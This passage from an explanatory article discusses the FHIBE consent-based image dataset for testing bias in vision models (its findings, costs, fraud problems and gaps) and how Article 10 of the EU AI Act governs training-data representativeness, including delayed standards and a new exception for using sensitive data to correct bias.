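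FHIBE can also reveal defaults. When the team had CLIP choose among labels that included a gender-neutral one, it gave the neutral label to 69% of the people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". Earlier tests found the same pattern with "a photo of a person". Counting the men and women in CLIP's training pictures wouldn't have been enough to find it.

But none of this identifies the cause inside the model. The detector may miss bald men because its training set had too few of them, or because hair makes the outline of any head easier to find. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to examine the training data or retrain the detector with more bald men. Xiang's team looked for recorded features that correlated with errors, but the cause could be something unrecorded that tends to occur with those features.

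Test sets can also give conflicting results. Programs that detect people in pictures did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, another test set. For one of these programs, Xiang's team found that the difference by skin tone depended largely on how much of the body was visible. Its performance did not differ significantly by skin tone among FHIBE images that showed most of the body. A company that used only one of the two test sets could have been wrong about whom its program fails.

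Collecting pictures with consent was expensive. The team bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and rejected almost two-thirds of them, mostly because of poor quality, faulty consent or copyright forms, or signs that the sender wasn't the person in the picture. Each image they kept therefore cost about $30. Checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, raising this to about $74. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers also worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years. By comparison, GeoDE's pictures of objects cost $1.08 each, not counting researchers' time.

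Fair pay may have attracted some of the fraud. The companies that collected the images offered more money for images of people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave senders a reason to submit somebody else's picture. After removing suspicious images, the team searched online for 400 of the remaining people, found 14, and excluded them too.

FHIBE also has gaps. Dividing its people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer. Everyone in it is an adult, so it can't reveal errors that affect only children. The team asked about disability but published only the totals to protect people's privacy, so other researchers can't use FHIBE to check whether a model makes more mistakes on disabled people.

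### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets rules on data for high-risk systems. These include systems used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and some AI in products that other safety laws regulate. An ordinary image generator would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 10 does little about many of the default errors in image generators and chatbots.

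James Davenport, who leads one of the groups writing European standards for the Act, quotes the central requirement in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). Data for training, validation and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

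Article 10 doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently representative". What is sufficient depends on the system's purpose and on the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. Nobody has had to comply yet, so there are no rulings to show what this means in practice, but earlier cases suggest some possibilities:

| Setting | What it could require |
|---|---|
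| Geographical | Developers check that patient records from Boston suit a hospital in Lisbon |
| Contextual | An X-ray program for a general hospital, unlike one for an adult ward, needs children's X-rays |
| Behavioural | A program that scores employees needs data on people who work in short bursts or use assistive tools |
| Functional | Developers of a police search tool test it on large databases, because a cut-off that works for unlocking a phone could produce many false matches |

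A dataset of 1,200 people can be "representative", in the sense that it matches the population exactly, and still include only 27 southern children. Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against them. They must identify any gaps in the data that prevent them from complying with the Act, and work out how to fill them. In practice, this seems to require something close to a coverage audit, though the developer still has to choose the groups and the threshold.

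Official standards should eventually give more guidance. A system that meets the relevant European standards is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for the Act, on quality management.

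Partly because of this delay, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the sensitive purposes the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The same amendments changed the rule on sensitive data, such as health records and information about ethnic origin. EU law normally restricts the use of this information, but auditors can't count how many people from each ethnic group are in a dataset if no one is allowed to record ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" condition, according to the National Law Review.

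*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sets out the main safeguards. Developers may use sensitive data only if artificial or anonymised data wouldn't work. They have to limit its reuse, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception also extends to other AI systems and models, so the developer of an ordinary chatbot could use it.

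Deleting the data protects the people it describes, but it makes later audits harder. If a developer filters the training data again or retrains the model a year later, the labels that revealed the first problem may no longer exist.
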